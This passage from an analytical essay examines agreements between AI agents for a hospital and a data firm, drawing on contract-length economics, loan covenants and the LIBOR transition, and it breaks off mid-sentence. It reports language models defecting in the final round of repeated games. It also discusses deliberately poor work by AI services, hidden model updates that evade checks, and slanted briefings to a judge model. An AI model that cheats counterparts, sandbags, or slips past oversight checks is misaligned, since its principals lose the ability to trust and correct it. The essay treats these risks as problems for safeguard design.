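Once the parties have agreed to talk, their agents need a way to find where their concepts differ. Janz, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Agent-to-Agent Ontology Reconciliation for Cognitive Network Management Systems*, propose a procedure for software that runs telecommunications networks. Their paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document that engineers submit to the body that writes internet standards, and is an individual submission with no official standing.

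First, each agent makes the concepts behind its own data explicit. The two agents then discuss the differences in ordinary language, using descriptions, examples, counter-examples and published standards, and asking a human expert if necessary. Next, they write a translator, a program that converts one side's data into the other's, and test it before using it. The agents use language models during the conversation, so everyday messages pass through ordinary code that behaves the same way each time. The agents return to the conversation when either side's data model changes, and the draft recommends explicit triggers for this.

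Janz and colleagues treat differences in names and structure as fairly easy, and a concept that one agent has and the other lacks as the hard case. The agent that lacks the concept can refuse it, apply a fixed policy, ask a human or extend its own ontology. The draft prefers extending the ontology when the available descriptions are good enough, and requires that someone authorise the extension and that others can audit it later. An extension can also be temporary. If the hospital asks whether anything trained on its files has left the firm's network, the agents could adopt a concept of "trained on" for that question and drop it afterwards.

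The default test is a round trip. The translator converts an item into the other agent's terms and back again, and should return the original. If $\phi$ converts B's descriptions into A's and $\psi$ converts them back, the test is whether

$$\psi(\phi(x)) = x$$

for each item $x$, and likewise in the other direction. This catches lost information. If A's terms have only one word for files and summaries, a summary may come back as a file. But any consistent one-to-one translation passes, including one that swaps two concepts. A translator that turned "patient file" into "synthetic patient" and "synthetic patient" into "patient file" would return every item perfectly and get every confidentiality decision about them wrong. The draft warns that agreement on what a term refers to doesn't settle how people use it, yet it relies on round trips to check this too. The hospital and the firm should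 also run their agreed cases through the translator and see whether the verdicts survive.

Nobody has tested the procedure. The draft contains three illustrations, which it describes as sketches, and no implementation or results. It doesn't claim that agents could always finish without human help. The idea of agents negotiating an ontology goes back at least to Bailin and Truszkowski's 2001 work on scientific archives, long before language models could hold such a conversation.

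The procedure would also be harder to apply to the hospital's agreement than to a network. An agent can extract a network's concepts from its written data model, but B would have to describe concepts that nobody has written down. The hospital and the firm also want different definitions of "record", whereas the operators of two networks both want the messages to arrive. A could learn what a trained model is and how it might reveal patients' notes without agreeing with B on who may buy one. Their principals would have to settle that by bargaining, because the agents would have nothing left to translate.

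The draft allows for differences that no explanation can bridge, and requires the agents to report them instead of inventing a match. The interim rule would then stay in force while the difference lasted, so the parties should choose one they could accept for years.

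## When should an agreement simply expire?

A trigger works only if somebody notices the change that should set it off, and the firm may never learn that a provider has altered B's model. *Auditing a Moving Target* found that four of six providers offer general model names that they redirect to newer models, and Mistral warns that such changes can affect users without notice. According to OpenAI's documentation, its infrastructure changes a few times a year, which can alter a model's output even if the model stays the same.

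A sunset clause ends an agreement on a set date even if nobody has noticed a misunderstanding, so a hidden one can last only until then. If B's concept of a record changes on day 10 of a 60-day agreement, A and B may misunderstand each other for up to 50 days.

### The best length for a term

A shorter term limits the damage from a hidden change but makes the parties renew more often. In a simple model of this tradeoff, updates that break the shared meaning arrive at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per day. Each undetected break costs $L$ per day until the agreement expires, and each renewal costs $c$. For the hospital, if a hidden break brings a daily risk of 1 in 3,000 that B makes a disclosure costing €30,000, then $L$ is an expected cost of €10 per day.

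In a term of $T$ days, the parties should expect $\lambda T$ breaks. A break is equally likely on any day, so on average it lasts $T/2$ days and costs $LT/2$. Dividing the expected loss by $T$ and adding the cost of renewal gives an average daily cost of

$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{L\lambda T}{2}.$$

This is smallest when its derivative, $-c/T^2 + L\lambda/2$, is zero, which happens at

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{L\lambda}}.$$

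With $c$ = €100, $L$ = €10 and one break every 180 days on average, the best term is 60 days. At that term, renewals and hidden breaks each cost about €1.67 a day.

The formula is accurate only when $\lambda T$ is small, because it charges for two breaks in the same term as if each did separate damage. If a second break adds no harm, the average daily cost is

$$\frac{c}{T} + L\left(1 - \frac{1-e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda T}\right),$$

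and the best $T$ satisfies $1-(1+\lambda T)e^{-\lambda T} = c\lambda/L$. In the example this gives about 68 days. The difference hardly matters, since a 60-day term costs less than 1% more than a 68-day one. A one-year term would cost nearly twice as much, about €6.0 a day instead of €3.1.

| Change to the example | Best term by the square-root formula | Best term in the exact model |
|---|---|---|
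| None | 60 days | 68 days |
| A break every 90 days | 42 days | 51 days |
| A break every 45 days | 30 days | 40 days |
| A break every 20 days | 20 days | 34 days |
| A break every 8 days | 13 days | No expiry |
| Renewal costs €25 | 30 days | 32 days |
| Renewal costs €1 | 6 days | 6 days |

The best term is much shorter when renewal is cheap. Two agents can negotiate for almost nothing, so most of the renewal cost $c$ is likely to come from fresh test cases and people's time. If the parties could cut $c$ to €1, they should renew nearly every week.

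Faster updates shorten the best term, but at these prices it never falls below about 33 days. Once breaks come every ten days or more often, renewal stops being worthwhile, because each renewal provides at most ten days of shared meaning on average, which saves no more than the €100 it costs. No expiry date will help parties whose agents change that quickly, so they need terms that survive updates.

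In the model, breaks stay hidden until the agreement expires. If the hospital sometimes finds one earlier, the term can be longer. The model also relies on renewal restoring shared meaning, which is harder to ensure. If each renewal repaired a hidden break only half the time, the average break would last one term longer. The square-root calculation would then give a term of about 35 days, at a daily cost of €5.8 instead of €3.3. If both agents merely confirm the old text at each renewal, they repair almost nothing, however often they renew.

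### How long people's contracts last

Economists have studied the same trade-off in wage contracts. The standard model comes from *On Indexation and Contract Length* (Gray, 1978). As described in *Discussion* (Knowles, 2010), a planner chooses the contract length that minimises the average loss from fixing wages in advance, plus a fixed cost for each contract. The economy drifts at random after signing, so the expected loss at any moment grows in proportion to the time since signing. Averaged over the contract, the loss is proportional to $T$, like the loss from hidden breaks, and the best length again follows a square-root rule.

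Gray also showed that the best length for a contract is shorter if it adjusts badly to inflation. By analogy, the hospital and the firm could let the clause on payments run much longer than the clause on patient records, since an update is less likely to change what "amount paid" means.

*Optimal Length of Labor Contracts* (Dye, 1985) analyses both fixed-term and variable-length contracts. A variable term makes sense if the parties can observe the relevant events, because they needn't renew while nothing has changed. They can't observe a hidden break, so guarding against one calls for a fixed expiry date.

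Rich and Tracy (2000), in *Uncertainty and Labor Contract Durations*, tested Gray's predictions on American union contracts from 1970 to 1995, each covering at least 1,000 workers. The average contract lasted about 33 months. Employers and unions signed shorter contracts when the economy was less certain, as Gray predicted. A rival theory predicted longer contracts in response to some kinds of uncertainty, because workers would want more insurance. But the finding of shorter contracts depends on how uncertainty is measured. One of three measures of inflation uncertainty showed no effect, and another researcher's measures of wider economic uncertainty gave the opposite result.

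Habit also affected contract length. Among contracts renewed on time, 93% ran for a whole number of years, and 80% of consecutive renewals kept the previous length. Agents have less reason to follow the calendar, but the people who approve their agreements may prefer terms that do.

Employers and unions sometimes reopened contracts before they expired. Rich and Tracy, in *Early Contract Renegotiation*, found that the main reason was large, infrequent price shocks. Unlike a price shock, a change in B's concepts may not be publicly visible, so the hospital should rely on its expiry date more than a union does.

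The model leaves out an advantage of long contracts, which is that they give each side more reason to invest in serving the other. The firm, for example, has little reason to adapt B to the hospital's files if the agreement may end after 60 days. The theory of hold-up therefore predicts longer commitments where such investments are larger. Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, found this pattern in 277 contracts between coal suppliers and electric utilities. But Kerkvliet and Shogren (2001) found that coal contracts became shorter as the same pairs of companies gained experience of trading together.

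The hospital and the firm can have both by letting some clauses expire sooner than others. They might fix the price for three years and let only the definition of "patient record" expire every 60 days. A few union contracts did something similar by scheduling a reopening where the parties had to negotiate only one future wage increase. Less than 5% of the contracts that Rich and Tracy studied had such a clause.

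States also put end dates on their agreements. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos assembled a random sample of 234 treaties, more than half of which were designed to be finite. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2016) reports that over 80% of the economic agreements had an end date, compared with just over half of the environmental ones. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005) found that, as in the model, finite terms were more common when the future was less certain and less common when they cost more.

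A finite term can also make an agreement possible. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, gives the example of the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to keep their large shares, while African producers expected to grow and wanted flexibility. All of them could accept the quotas for a limited time. They kept cooperating after each treaty ended and changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%.

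The firm might likewise accept a two-month ban on sharing trained models when it would never accept a permanent one. Finite terms may also shorten negotiations. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, a 2014 study of a random sample of treaties, found that those without end dates took twice as long to negotiate. However, these end dates mostly let states adjust to observable changes in economic and political conditions. The treaties show that a series of short agreements can support long cooperation, but they provide little evidence on whether renewing an agreement fixes the problem when the meaning of its terms has changed.

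### Payment authorizations that expire

Agents already use expiry dates when they make payments. AP2, a protocol for purchases by AI agents, lets a user authorize a particular task by signing an "open mandate", which states what the agent may buy and from whom. In the example in AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the mandate expires one hour after issue, while the payment credential lasts more than six years.

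AP2's authorization model doesn't list an expiry time among a mandate's required fields. But the specification recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task, according to Eco's guide to the protocol. A mandate may become useless before it expires, because the agent must narrow it after each successful purchase.

These mandates avoid most of the hospital's difficulties. The example identifies the product and the merchant by code, and the shop must refuse the purchase if the mandate contains a type of condition it doesn't recognise. The one-hour limit also leaves little time for an update. Expiry mainly limits what an agent can do with old authority, so the protocol is a good model for B's permission to open files but has little bearing on a promise of secrecy.

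Very short terms also cause failures. *ContractBench* (2026) describes deployed agents that repeatedly obtain a time-limited link or signed token and then use it too late, so the next tool rejects it. If B's access to the hospital's files expired every hour, an agent that handled time badly could interrupt the analysis even though nobody's concepts had changed.

### The last round

An end date can also give the parties a reason to cheat. The standard illustration is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both sides get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. A side that cheats alone gets 5, and the other gets 0. Suppose that each side cooperates until the other cheats, and then cheats forever. If the chance of another round is always $\delta$, cooperation is worth $3/(1-\delta)$ in total, while cheating is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperation pays at least as well if

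$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which simplifies to $\delta \ge 1/2$.

An agreement enforced by the threat of future punishment breaks down if both sides know which round is last. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both sides cheat. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) proves the equivalent result for a game in which one agent gives up some of its own payoff to help another.

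Language models don't all follow this logic. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play games with these payoffs and an announced end after ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round 9 and never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, while GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated. People in similar experiments usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round.

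Cooperation rates also changed between model generations, falling from 50.3% to 1.5% across OpenAI's small models and rising from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's Flash models. An update could therefore change what B does on the final day even if B's concept of a record stays the same. All these models are now well behind the best ones, and a game with a stated payoff table is much simpler than a contract, so the percentages don't predict how B would behave.

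One remedy is to make the end uncertain. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), the models weren't told that the game would stop after 15 rounds, and their cooperation rate stayed between 0.89 and 0.95 to the end. The hospital can't hide an expiry date written in the agreement, but the parties could have a computer end the agreement at random, with a 1 in 60 chance each day, so that the chance of another day would always be far above one half.

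This would raise costs because some terms would run much longer than others, so a hidden break would last $T$ days on average instead of $T/2$. With the earlier figures, the lowest daily cost would rise from €3.33 to €4.71, at an average term of 42 days. Some models may also ignore the chance of stopping. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's model never cheated first, even with a 75% chance of stopping after each round. Gemini became more ruthless as that chance rose, and at 75% it always cheated.

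Renewal that depends on good conduct works better in an ordinary contract. Suppose each day of a 60-day term is one round. Cheating on the last day gains 2, but if the parties renew, the cheater loses 2 to punishment on every day of the next term, so about a 1 in 60 chance of renewal is enough to deter it. This works only if the other side discovers the cheating and the gain from one day is small. B could, for example, sell the hospital's whole archive on day 60 for more than the next term is worth.

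For that case, the hospital needs to hold a deposit from the firm until well after the agreement expires. The deposit has to exceed what the firm could earn from a final disclosure, divided by the chance that the hospital would discover it. If the firm could earn €100,000 and the hospital had a 50% chance of discovering the disclosure, the deposit should be more than €200,000.

### Renewing without a real choice

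Companies often write contracts that renew automatically unless someone objects. This avoids an accidental lapse, but it defeats the purpose of a sunset clause, because a party that hasn't noticed a change has no reason to object. In the model, such a renewal never repairs a break. When counting treaties, *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2009) treats one that is extended, even by default, as the same agreement, and a renegotiated one as new.

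*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a treaty that would end after five years, by which time a new organization should have proposed conditions for relaxing the limits on AI development. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they would have to either agree to a two-year extension or end the treaty. Before the hospital and the firm renew their agreement, both agents should have to decide a new set of cases and compare their verdicts, and a person should review any disagreement.

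Requiring a decision to renew gives an advantage to whichever side would lose less from a lapse. Suppose the hospital would lose €2,000 a day without B's analyses, while the firm would lose €500 a day in fees. On day 60 the firm can ask for a higher price and wait, and with six renewals a year it could do this six times.

American labour law reduces this pressure. As Rich and Tracy note, the terms of employment in a union agreement stay in force after it expires until the parties sign a new one or reach a bargaining impasse. In their sample, 35% of negotiations finished late, with the new terms backdated. But if the hospital and the firm kept the old terms in force during negotiations, the firm could preserve an outdated meaning by prolonging them.

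A short extension is a reasonable compromise. The parties could start checking their verdicts 15 days before the agreement expires and allow one 15-day extension at the old price. During the extension, B would follow the interim rule that applies after a trigger and send out nothing of a new kind. If the price isn't among the terms that expire, the firm also can't use the renewal to raise it.

Deferred payments need similar care. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) considers how to pay an AI provider for real effort when the client can't tell bad luck from deliberately poor work. Over a fixed term, the cheapest effective reward is a large payment due only if every task succeeds. But AI services usually run indefinitely or let either side leave at any time, and the paper shows that a fixed-term scheme can then discourage effort. If the hospital owed the firm a bonus for 60 days of perfect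 work, the hospital could leave on day 59 and keep the money. The agreement should state how much the firm has earned by any given day, and that the hospital still owes that amount after either side leaves.

### What has to outlast the agreement

A travel contract can simply expire, because the family gets its deposit back and the two agents part. The hospital's agreement can't, because the firm will still hold patients' files, which will be just as sensitive as before. If the duty of confidentiality expired too, the firm could wait and then sell them.

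The parties should therefore separate the permissions that expire from the duties that survive:

| Part of the agreement | When it ends |
|---|---|
| B's permission to open and analyse files | Day 60, unless both sides renew |
| The firm's duty to return or delete the files | When the firm has done so, within 30 days of expiry |
| The hospital's duty to pay for finished work | When it has paid |
| The firm's deposit | 180 days after expiry, if no disclosure has come to light |
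| The duty not to disclose | Never |

Exempting the duty not to disclose from expiry protects the files but brings back the original problem. The duty relies on the term "patient record", which now has to keep its meaning indefinitely, with no renewals at which the agents can check it. The sunset clause refreshes the meaning of the permissions, whose breaches are easier to repair, but not the meaning of the duty not to disclose, which matters most.

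The hospital can reduce this problem by making the surviving duty broader than the original one. While B is working for the hospital, a ban on sending out anything derived from the files would stop it from publishing even an average length of stay. After expiry B has no more work to do on the files, so the same ban would hinder the firm much less. The clause could bar anything anyone has produced from the files from leaving the firm's network without the hospital's written consent. B then wouldn't have to decide whether a summary or a trained model is a record.

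Under this clause, selling a patient's file or sharing the trained model after expiry is clearly a breach. The duty to delete files doesn't obviously cover the firm's own continued use of the model, so the parties have to settle at signing whether to allow it. A rented sub-agent may still hold a summary after B has deleted its own copy. B's contract with the sub-agent therefore needs its own duty that survives expiry, and the firm should answer for any breach of it.

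The firm might also retire B soon after the agreement ends, which is another reason for the firm, rather than B, to owe the surviving duty. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* points out that agents that have completed their missions leave behind identities, reputations and references to contracts, and that somebody has to define how to archive and retire them.

An expiry date cannot undo a disclosure B has already made. The square-root formula can include this risk in $L$, but only as an average over possible outcomes. The formula suits an agreement about invoices better, because a misreading there adds a little to the bill each day and the parties can correct the total later.

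## Do combined clauses work better than single ones?

Each mechanism so far leaves a gap that another might fill. An expiry date limits how long a misunderstanding lasts but can't undo a disclosure, and a frozen judge gives quick verdicts but gradually goes out of date. Combining them might help, but it takes more work, and the parts could all fail for the same reason. There seem to be no experiments on this with AI agents. The best evidence comes from bank loans, because lenders have long written contracts in terms that somebody else keeps redefining.

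### Loans and changing accounting rules

A loan agreement usually contains covenants, which are limits on the borrower's finances. One covenant might cap a company's liabilities at four times its annual earnings. If the company exceeds the limit, the bank can step in early, for instance by demanding a higher interest rate.

Accounting rules, known in the United States as GAAP, determine what counts as "liabilities" and "earnings". The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) sets these rules and issued nearly 17 changes a year between 2009 and 2018, according to *The Treatment of Accounting Changes in Covenants and Debt Contracting Efficiency* (Zhu, 2020). One change made companies put ordinary leases on their balance sheets. A company with earnings of $100 million and liabilities of $380 million would have met the limit above. If the new rule added $50 million of leases, the company would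 have broken the limit, although its business had not changed. In the notation $f_B(c) = r(d(c))$, the rule $r$ stayed the same and the description $d$ changed, as in an ontology change.

Loan agreements deal with such changes in three ways:

- A frozen definition applies the rules in force at signing for the whole life of the loan. The borrower may then have to keep two sets of accounts.
- A floating definition applies whatever rules are current.
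- A frozen-on-request definition applies the current rules until the borrower or the lenders object to a change. The covenant then goes back to the earlier rules, in many agreements while the parties negotiate an amendment.

A 2016 credit agreement of Abbott Laboratories, a healthcare company, illustrates the third design, which combines a trigger, an interim rule and renegotiation. If either side objects to a rule change that affects a covenant, both must negotiate in good faith to preserve the covenant's "original intent". Until they agree, the old rules apply, and Abbott must give the lenders a reconciliation of the results under the old and new rules. The share of loan agreements in Zhu's sample that use this design grew from 7.4% in 1996 to 66.5% in 2017.

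Moss Adams' *How Will the New Lease Accounting Standard Impact Loan Covenants?* explains that FASB expected such clauses to absorb much of the lease rule's effect. Bonds are less well protected. Analysis Group's *Keeping covenants* describes a study of 89 large American companies, which found that most of their bond terms gave no guidance on accounting changes.

### Why an option to freeze could help

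A rule change can make a covenant a better or worse measure of the borrower's health, and it can make the covenant stricter or looser. Zhu assumes that borrowers block any change that makes a covenant stricter, while lenders block only changes that make it a worse measure. Before any renegotiation, the three designs then handle the four kinds of change as follows:

| Effect of the rule change | Frozen | Floating | Frozen on request |
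|---|---|---|---|
| Better measure, stricter limit | Wrongly excluded | Rightly included | Wrongly excluded, because the borrower objects |
| Better measure, looser limit | Wrongly excluded | Rightly included | Rightly included |
| Worse measure, stricter limit | Rightly excluded | Wrongly included | Rightly excluded |
| Worse measure, looser limit | Rightly excluded | Wrongly included | Rightly excluded, because the lender objects |

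The third design leads to one kind of mistake rather than two, as the others do. But this depends on lenders caring more about accuracy than strictness. If lenders objected to every looser limit, one side or the other would block every relevant change, and the clause would work like a frozen one.

The hospital is in the same position as the lender. If the updated B distinguishes real patients from synthetic ones who match no real person, its new reading of "patient record" is looser and arguably better. A hospital that wants only the strictest reading would block the new one, and the option to freeze would then not benefit the parties.

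### What happened in real loans

Zhu collected 18,923 loan agreements and looked for false alarms and missed warnings. Zhu counted a covenant violation as a false alarm if the company's shares had beaten the market for two quarters in a row. To detect missed warnings, Zhu took companies whose shares had fallen more than 28% relative to the market in a month and counted the months until the next violation.

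With frozen-on-request clauses, false alarms were 20.0% less likely than with floating clauses and 21.4% less likely than with frozen ones. The time from the fall in the share price to a violation was 25.2% shorter than with floating clauses and 14.9% shorter than with frozen ones. A second measure of false alarms, based on credit-rating upgrades, gave similar results.

Companies and banks don't choose their clauses at random, though. Well-known lenders favour the third design, and they may also choose or monitor borrowers better. Zhu corrected for this with the economist James Heckman's method, which first models who chooses the clause and then adjusts the comparison. The method works best with a variable that affects the choice of clause but not the later errors. For this, Zhu used the number of accounting changes in the year before signing.

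The direction of the effect on false alarms is more reliable than its size. Without the correction, the estimated effect has the same direction and remains statistically significant, but the coefficients are only about a tenth as large. The data also contain only 163 false alarms in 10,503 observations, or 1.6%. Zhu calculates the 20.0% as a marginal effect, which normally means percentage points, and a fall of 20 points is hard to reconcile with such a low rate.

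The missed-warning measure has a weakness too, because only 387 of the 1,322 loans in that test had a violation after the price fall. For the rest, Zhu counted the months until the loan matured or the data ended.

The advantage was clearest in the three years after important accounting changes, as expected if the clauses are the cause. During the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, the reduction in false alarms was no longer significant. Zhu suggests that banks short of capital wanted violations because these let them demand better terms. The advantage disappeared when borrowers and lenders were likely to disagree about a change, such as a rule on market valuations for companies whose valuations were unreliable. The hospital and the firm will often disagree about such changes, because the firm can sell what a looser reading of "record" allows.

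Compulsory negotiation seems to help with the more dangerous error, missed warnings. Agreements that required talks after a request did better at avoiding them, while those that simply restored the old rules did better at avoiding false alarms. The published version, *Treatment of Accounting Changes and Covenant Violation Errors* (Zhu, 2024), also finds fewer errors of both kinds and argues that the duty to negotiate in good faith prevents opportunistic freezes. But the 2020 draft had no data on who asked for a freeze, so this explanation remains partly a guess. The tests also covered only loans of five years or longer.

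*A Theory of Covenant Accounting Adjustment* (Gao, 2026) suggests that harmful mistakes are harder to correct than false alarms. In its model, adjustments to the accounts always correct false alarms, but they correct undue optimism only when the error is small. Managers may also waste effort looking for errors. The hospital should expect a similar imbalance, because the firm will complain whenever a clause blocks a harmless output but has little reason to report a harmful one that gets through.

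### The move towards freezing and its price

Christensen and Nikolaev (2017), in *Contracting on GAAP Changes*, studied 16,655 American credit agreements from 1994 to 2012 and found a marked shift towards excluding accounting changes. The shift accompanied a change in standard setters' priorities towards relevance and international harmonisation, so parties may have stopped trusting new rules to suit their contracts. According to Zhu, most earlier studies counted clauses that freeze the rules only on request as frozen, so part of the shift may be towards the option to freeze rather than permanent freezing.

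Beatty, Ramesh and Weber (2002), in *The importance of accounting changes in debt contracts*, found that interest rates were lower on loans that froze the accounting rules. Rates were 0.71 percentage points lower when a loan excluded accounting changes that FASB required, and 0.84 points lower when it excluded changes that the borrower chose. On a loan of $100 million, the larger figure comes to $840,000 a year. They conclude that borrowers will pay substantially more to keep their flexibility and avoid duplicate records.

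An update to B is more like a change the borrower chose, because the firm decides when to make it and may profit from the new reading. If the firm wants that reading to count, the hospital can reasonably ask for a lower price, though we can't tell from the loan figures how much lower.

### A term that lost its referent

Accounting terms still refer to something after their meaning changes, but the London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, eventually stopped referring to anything. It was an average of the interest rates at which large banks said they could borrow from each other without collateral, and lenders used it to set variable interest rates. After the financial crisis, banks did much less of this kind of borrowing, and investigators found that some had manipulated the rates they reported. The panel of banks behind the dollar rate ended on 30 June 2023.

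The Federal Reserve had convened a committee, the Alternative Reference Rates Committee (ARRC), to find a replacement. In its closing report, ARRC (2023) estimates that some $200 trillion of contracts used dollar LIBOR. Most had fallback clauses that would have worked if nobody published the rate for a few days, but not if it ended for good. These clauses typically began by asking banks for quotes, which banks were unlikely to give. What came next depended on the contract:

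| Type of contract | If no quotes arrived |
|---|---|
| Interest-rate derivatives | The contract specified no payment |
| Business loans | The borrower paid another rate, usually well above LIBOR |
| Floating-rate notes | The last published LIBOR applied from then on |

The notes would have kept using an old value of LIBOR, which would have turned a variable rate into a fixed one and defeated the purpose of using LIBOR. A frozen reading of "patient record" could fail in the same way, by giving the same verdicts as before while patients' details leave by a new route. Adjustable mortgages usually let the loan holder name a successor rate, but typically didn't cover how to adjust the margin added to it.

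Changing the clauses was often impractical because every lender or noteholder had to consent. ARRC at first recommended two kinds of new clause for business loans. One left the parties to agree on a replacement rate later, and the other named the replacement in advance. In 2020 ARRC dropped the first kind because it was harder to implement.

ARRC's *Fallback Contract Language* records that derivatives traders could adopt a common set of new definitions, which took effect in early 2021. Congress passed the LIBOR Act in March 2022 for contracts that nobody could fix, and the Federal Reserve then chose replacement rates. ARRC's *LIBOR Legacy Playbook* (2022) explains that dollar LIBOR contracts under US law should now have some workable fallback. The transition avoided serious disruption but took billions of dollars and millions of hours of work.

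Contracts under English law had no such Act to rely on. Standard Chartered, a British bank, had issued $750 million of preference shares in 2006, with no end date and a dividend tied to LIBOR from 2017. *Standard Chartered Plc v Guaranty Nominees Limited and Ors* (Flaux and Foxton, 2024) describes the shares' definition of LIBOR, which had three fallbacks. The first two relied on quotes that banks would no longer give, and the third referred back to LIBOR itself. The bank proposed a new rate to its investors and got 67% of the votes, but needed 75%. Some investors argued that it had to buy back the shares instead.

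According to the High Court's summary of *Standard Chartered PLC v Guaranty Nominees Limited* (2024), the shares could continue because the contract contained an unwritten term requiring a reasonable alternative to LIBOR. The court reasoned that LIBOR was only a means of measuring what banks paid to borrow, and that the fallbacks showed the parties wanted the contract to survive without it.

A court might also save the hospital's clause by looking at its purpose. But nobody has published an accepted replacement for "patient record", whereas regulators and markets had already endorsed one for LIBOR. Even with an expedited hearing, the LIBOR case took six months from the bank's claim to the judgment.

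### How far the loan evidence carries over

Accounting rules change slowly and in public. A 2016 loan to AT&T specified how to treat the new lease standard more than two years before it took effect. But the firm can update B overnight without telling anyone, and the hospital can't ask to freeze a change it hasn't heard about. Any accountant can also still apply the old accounting rules because they remain in print, while B's old concept of a record exists only in the old model's weights, which somebody has to keep.

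The problem is also easier when the terms are numerical. A company can calculate its liabilities under both sets of rules and show the difference. The replacement for LIBOR included a fixed adjustment for its average gap from the old rate. No similar adjustment can turn one reading of "record" into another.

The percentages in the loan studies therefore don't predict how well a similar clause would work for agents, but some of the design carries over, especially Abbott's reconciliation duty. The firm could keep the old B for a while after each update, run both versions on the same cases and give the hospital every case where their verdicts differ. The hospital would then learn about the change without having to detect it. This wouldn't help with a case that the old B had no way to describe.

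Zhu's evidence favours renegotiation, but ARRC moved away from it. Much of the difference probably comes from the number of parties. Zhu found that frozen-on-request clauses became more common as the number of lenders grew, but only up to a point, after which renegotiation probably became too difficult. The hospital and the firm are only two parties, so they can reasonably plan to negotiate, with a default written in advance in case they can't agree. If fifty hospitals signed the same agreement, they should rely more on the default.

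### A combined agreement for the patient records

The hospital and the firm could combine the mechanisms as follows:

1. **Purpose.** The agreement states that its aim is to stop outsiders from learning about identifiable patients.
2. **Formal clause.** A program controls everything that leaves the firm's network. As before, $R$ is the set of the hospital's files and $P$ the set of approved recipients. Let $G$ be a list of approved outputs, such as averages over at least 1,000 patients. Item $x$ may go to recipient $y$ without further checks only if
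$$y \in P \;\lor\; \text{inputs}(x) \cap R = \varnothing \;\lor\; x \in G,$$
where $\text{inputs}(x)$ includes everything that anyone used, directly or indirectly, to produce $x$.
3. **Anchor set.** The eight agreed cases and their reasons guide B and the judge, and a neutral third party holds further cases to test each new version of B.
4. **Frozen judge.** If the program stops an item, the firm can ask a model that runs inside the hospital's network. The judge reads a briefing from each side and can answer "complied", "breached" or "not settled". It can release an item only if it answers "complied" to every wording of the question.
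5. **Objection.** Either party can suspend a release within five days by describing what worries it. An objection starts a review of that term but not of the price.
6. **Other triggers.** A failed test, an answer of "not settled" or a change to B outside the plan approved at signing also starts a review.
7. **Interim rule.** During a review, only the disputed item is on hold. Each side has 15 days to reply and pays a penalty if it is late.
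8. **Expiry.** B's permission to use the files ends after 60 days unless both sides renew it. The duty not to disclose survives in its broader form, which covers anything produced from the files.

The last clause works like ARRC's prewritten fallbacks. If the parties never agree on what a record is, a broader term that doesn't use the word "record" applies instead.

The formal clause alone would protect the files well but block many harmless outputs. The judge and the anchor set mainly help to release those outputs. Suppose the firm wants to send a conference a chart based on 600 patients. The program stops the chart because it isn't on the list $G$. The judge would probably clear it because it resembles the published average in the anchor set, and the hospital would have five days to object.

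### Running the two undecided cases

On day 20, the firm updates B, which can now train models. The plan approved at signing doesn't mention this ability, so the update should start a review. Even if the firm doesn't report the update, B can't send the resulting model to a buyer, because the model's inputs include files in $R$ and the buyer isn't in $P$.

The firm then asks the judge, whose verdict may depend on how the briefings describe the model. If the judge's answers differ, the model stays where it is and the parties negotiate. If the judge answers "complied" every time, the hospital can still object. The parties might agree that the firm may share the model only with researchers who accept the same conditions that apply to the files. They would add that verdict to a new version of the agreement. If they can't agree, B's permission to use the files ends on day 60, and the broader duty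 keeps the model inside the firm's network.

B gets a definite answer at every stage, even if it is "not yet". The firm bears most of the cost, because a buyer may not wait.

B wants a rented sub-agent on another company's server to read a summary of a patient's file. The program blocks the summary because the company isn't on the list. The anchor set doesn't settle whether the sub-agent should be allowed to read it. Like the insurer in the first case, the sub-agent can read a patient's details, but unlike the insurer, it is working for the hospital's purposes. The judge might rule either way, so the parties may have to negotiate.

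This negotiation should be easier, since both sides may want the analysis finished sooner. They could approve the company on conditions like those PhysioNet sets for cloud services and make the firm responsible for any breach. In the meantime, B can do the work itself, more slowly.

If the sub-agent runs on a machine the firm rents from a cloud company, the program may not detect the disclosure, just as it would miss B itself moving to an outside provider. The parties should therefore list the approved machines at signing instead of relying on the phrase "the firm's network".

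### Failures that the layers cover and share

Some failures of one layer are well within the reach of another:

| Failure | What limits it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The updated B reads "record" too narrowly | The formal clause and the anchor set | B misreads a kind of output already in $G$ |
| One side gives the judge a slanted briefing | The other side's briefing and the right to object | Neither side knows the important fact |
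| The firm hides an update | The check on outgoing items and the expiry date | Patients' details leave by a route that nobody checks |
| The parties can't agree on a new meaning | The interim rule and the broader surviving duty | Useful work stops |

Like Kota's panel of judges, the layers can share mistakes. If three checks each miss 10% of harmful disclosures and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.1%. But if 5% of those disclosures involve something that none of the checks can detect, the combined miss rate is at least 5%, fifty times as high. Adding checks also blocks more harmless outputs. If each check independently blocks 5% of them and an output has to pass all three, about 14% are blocked.

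The layers here share weaknesses. The formal clause and much of the judge's evidence depend on the log of inputs and outputs. The same people write the list $G$, the anchors and the judge's prompt at about the same time, so a danger nobody had thought of at signing could be missing from all three.

Published averages give a simple example. Suppose 40,000 patients stayed an average of exactly 5 days, and B publishes this figure. Later it publishes an average of 4.998000 days for the same group without one patient. Each average covers far more than 1,000 people, so the formal clause allows both. The anchor set contains a nearly identical case marked "complied", and the judge, if anyone asked it, would probably approve each figure separately. But anyone who has both can calculate

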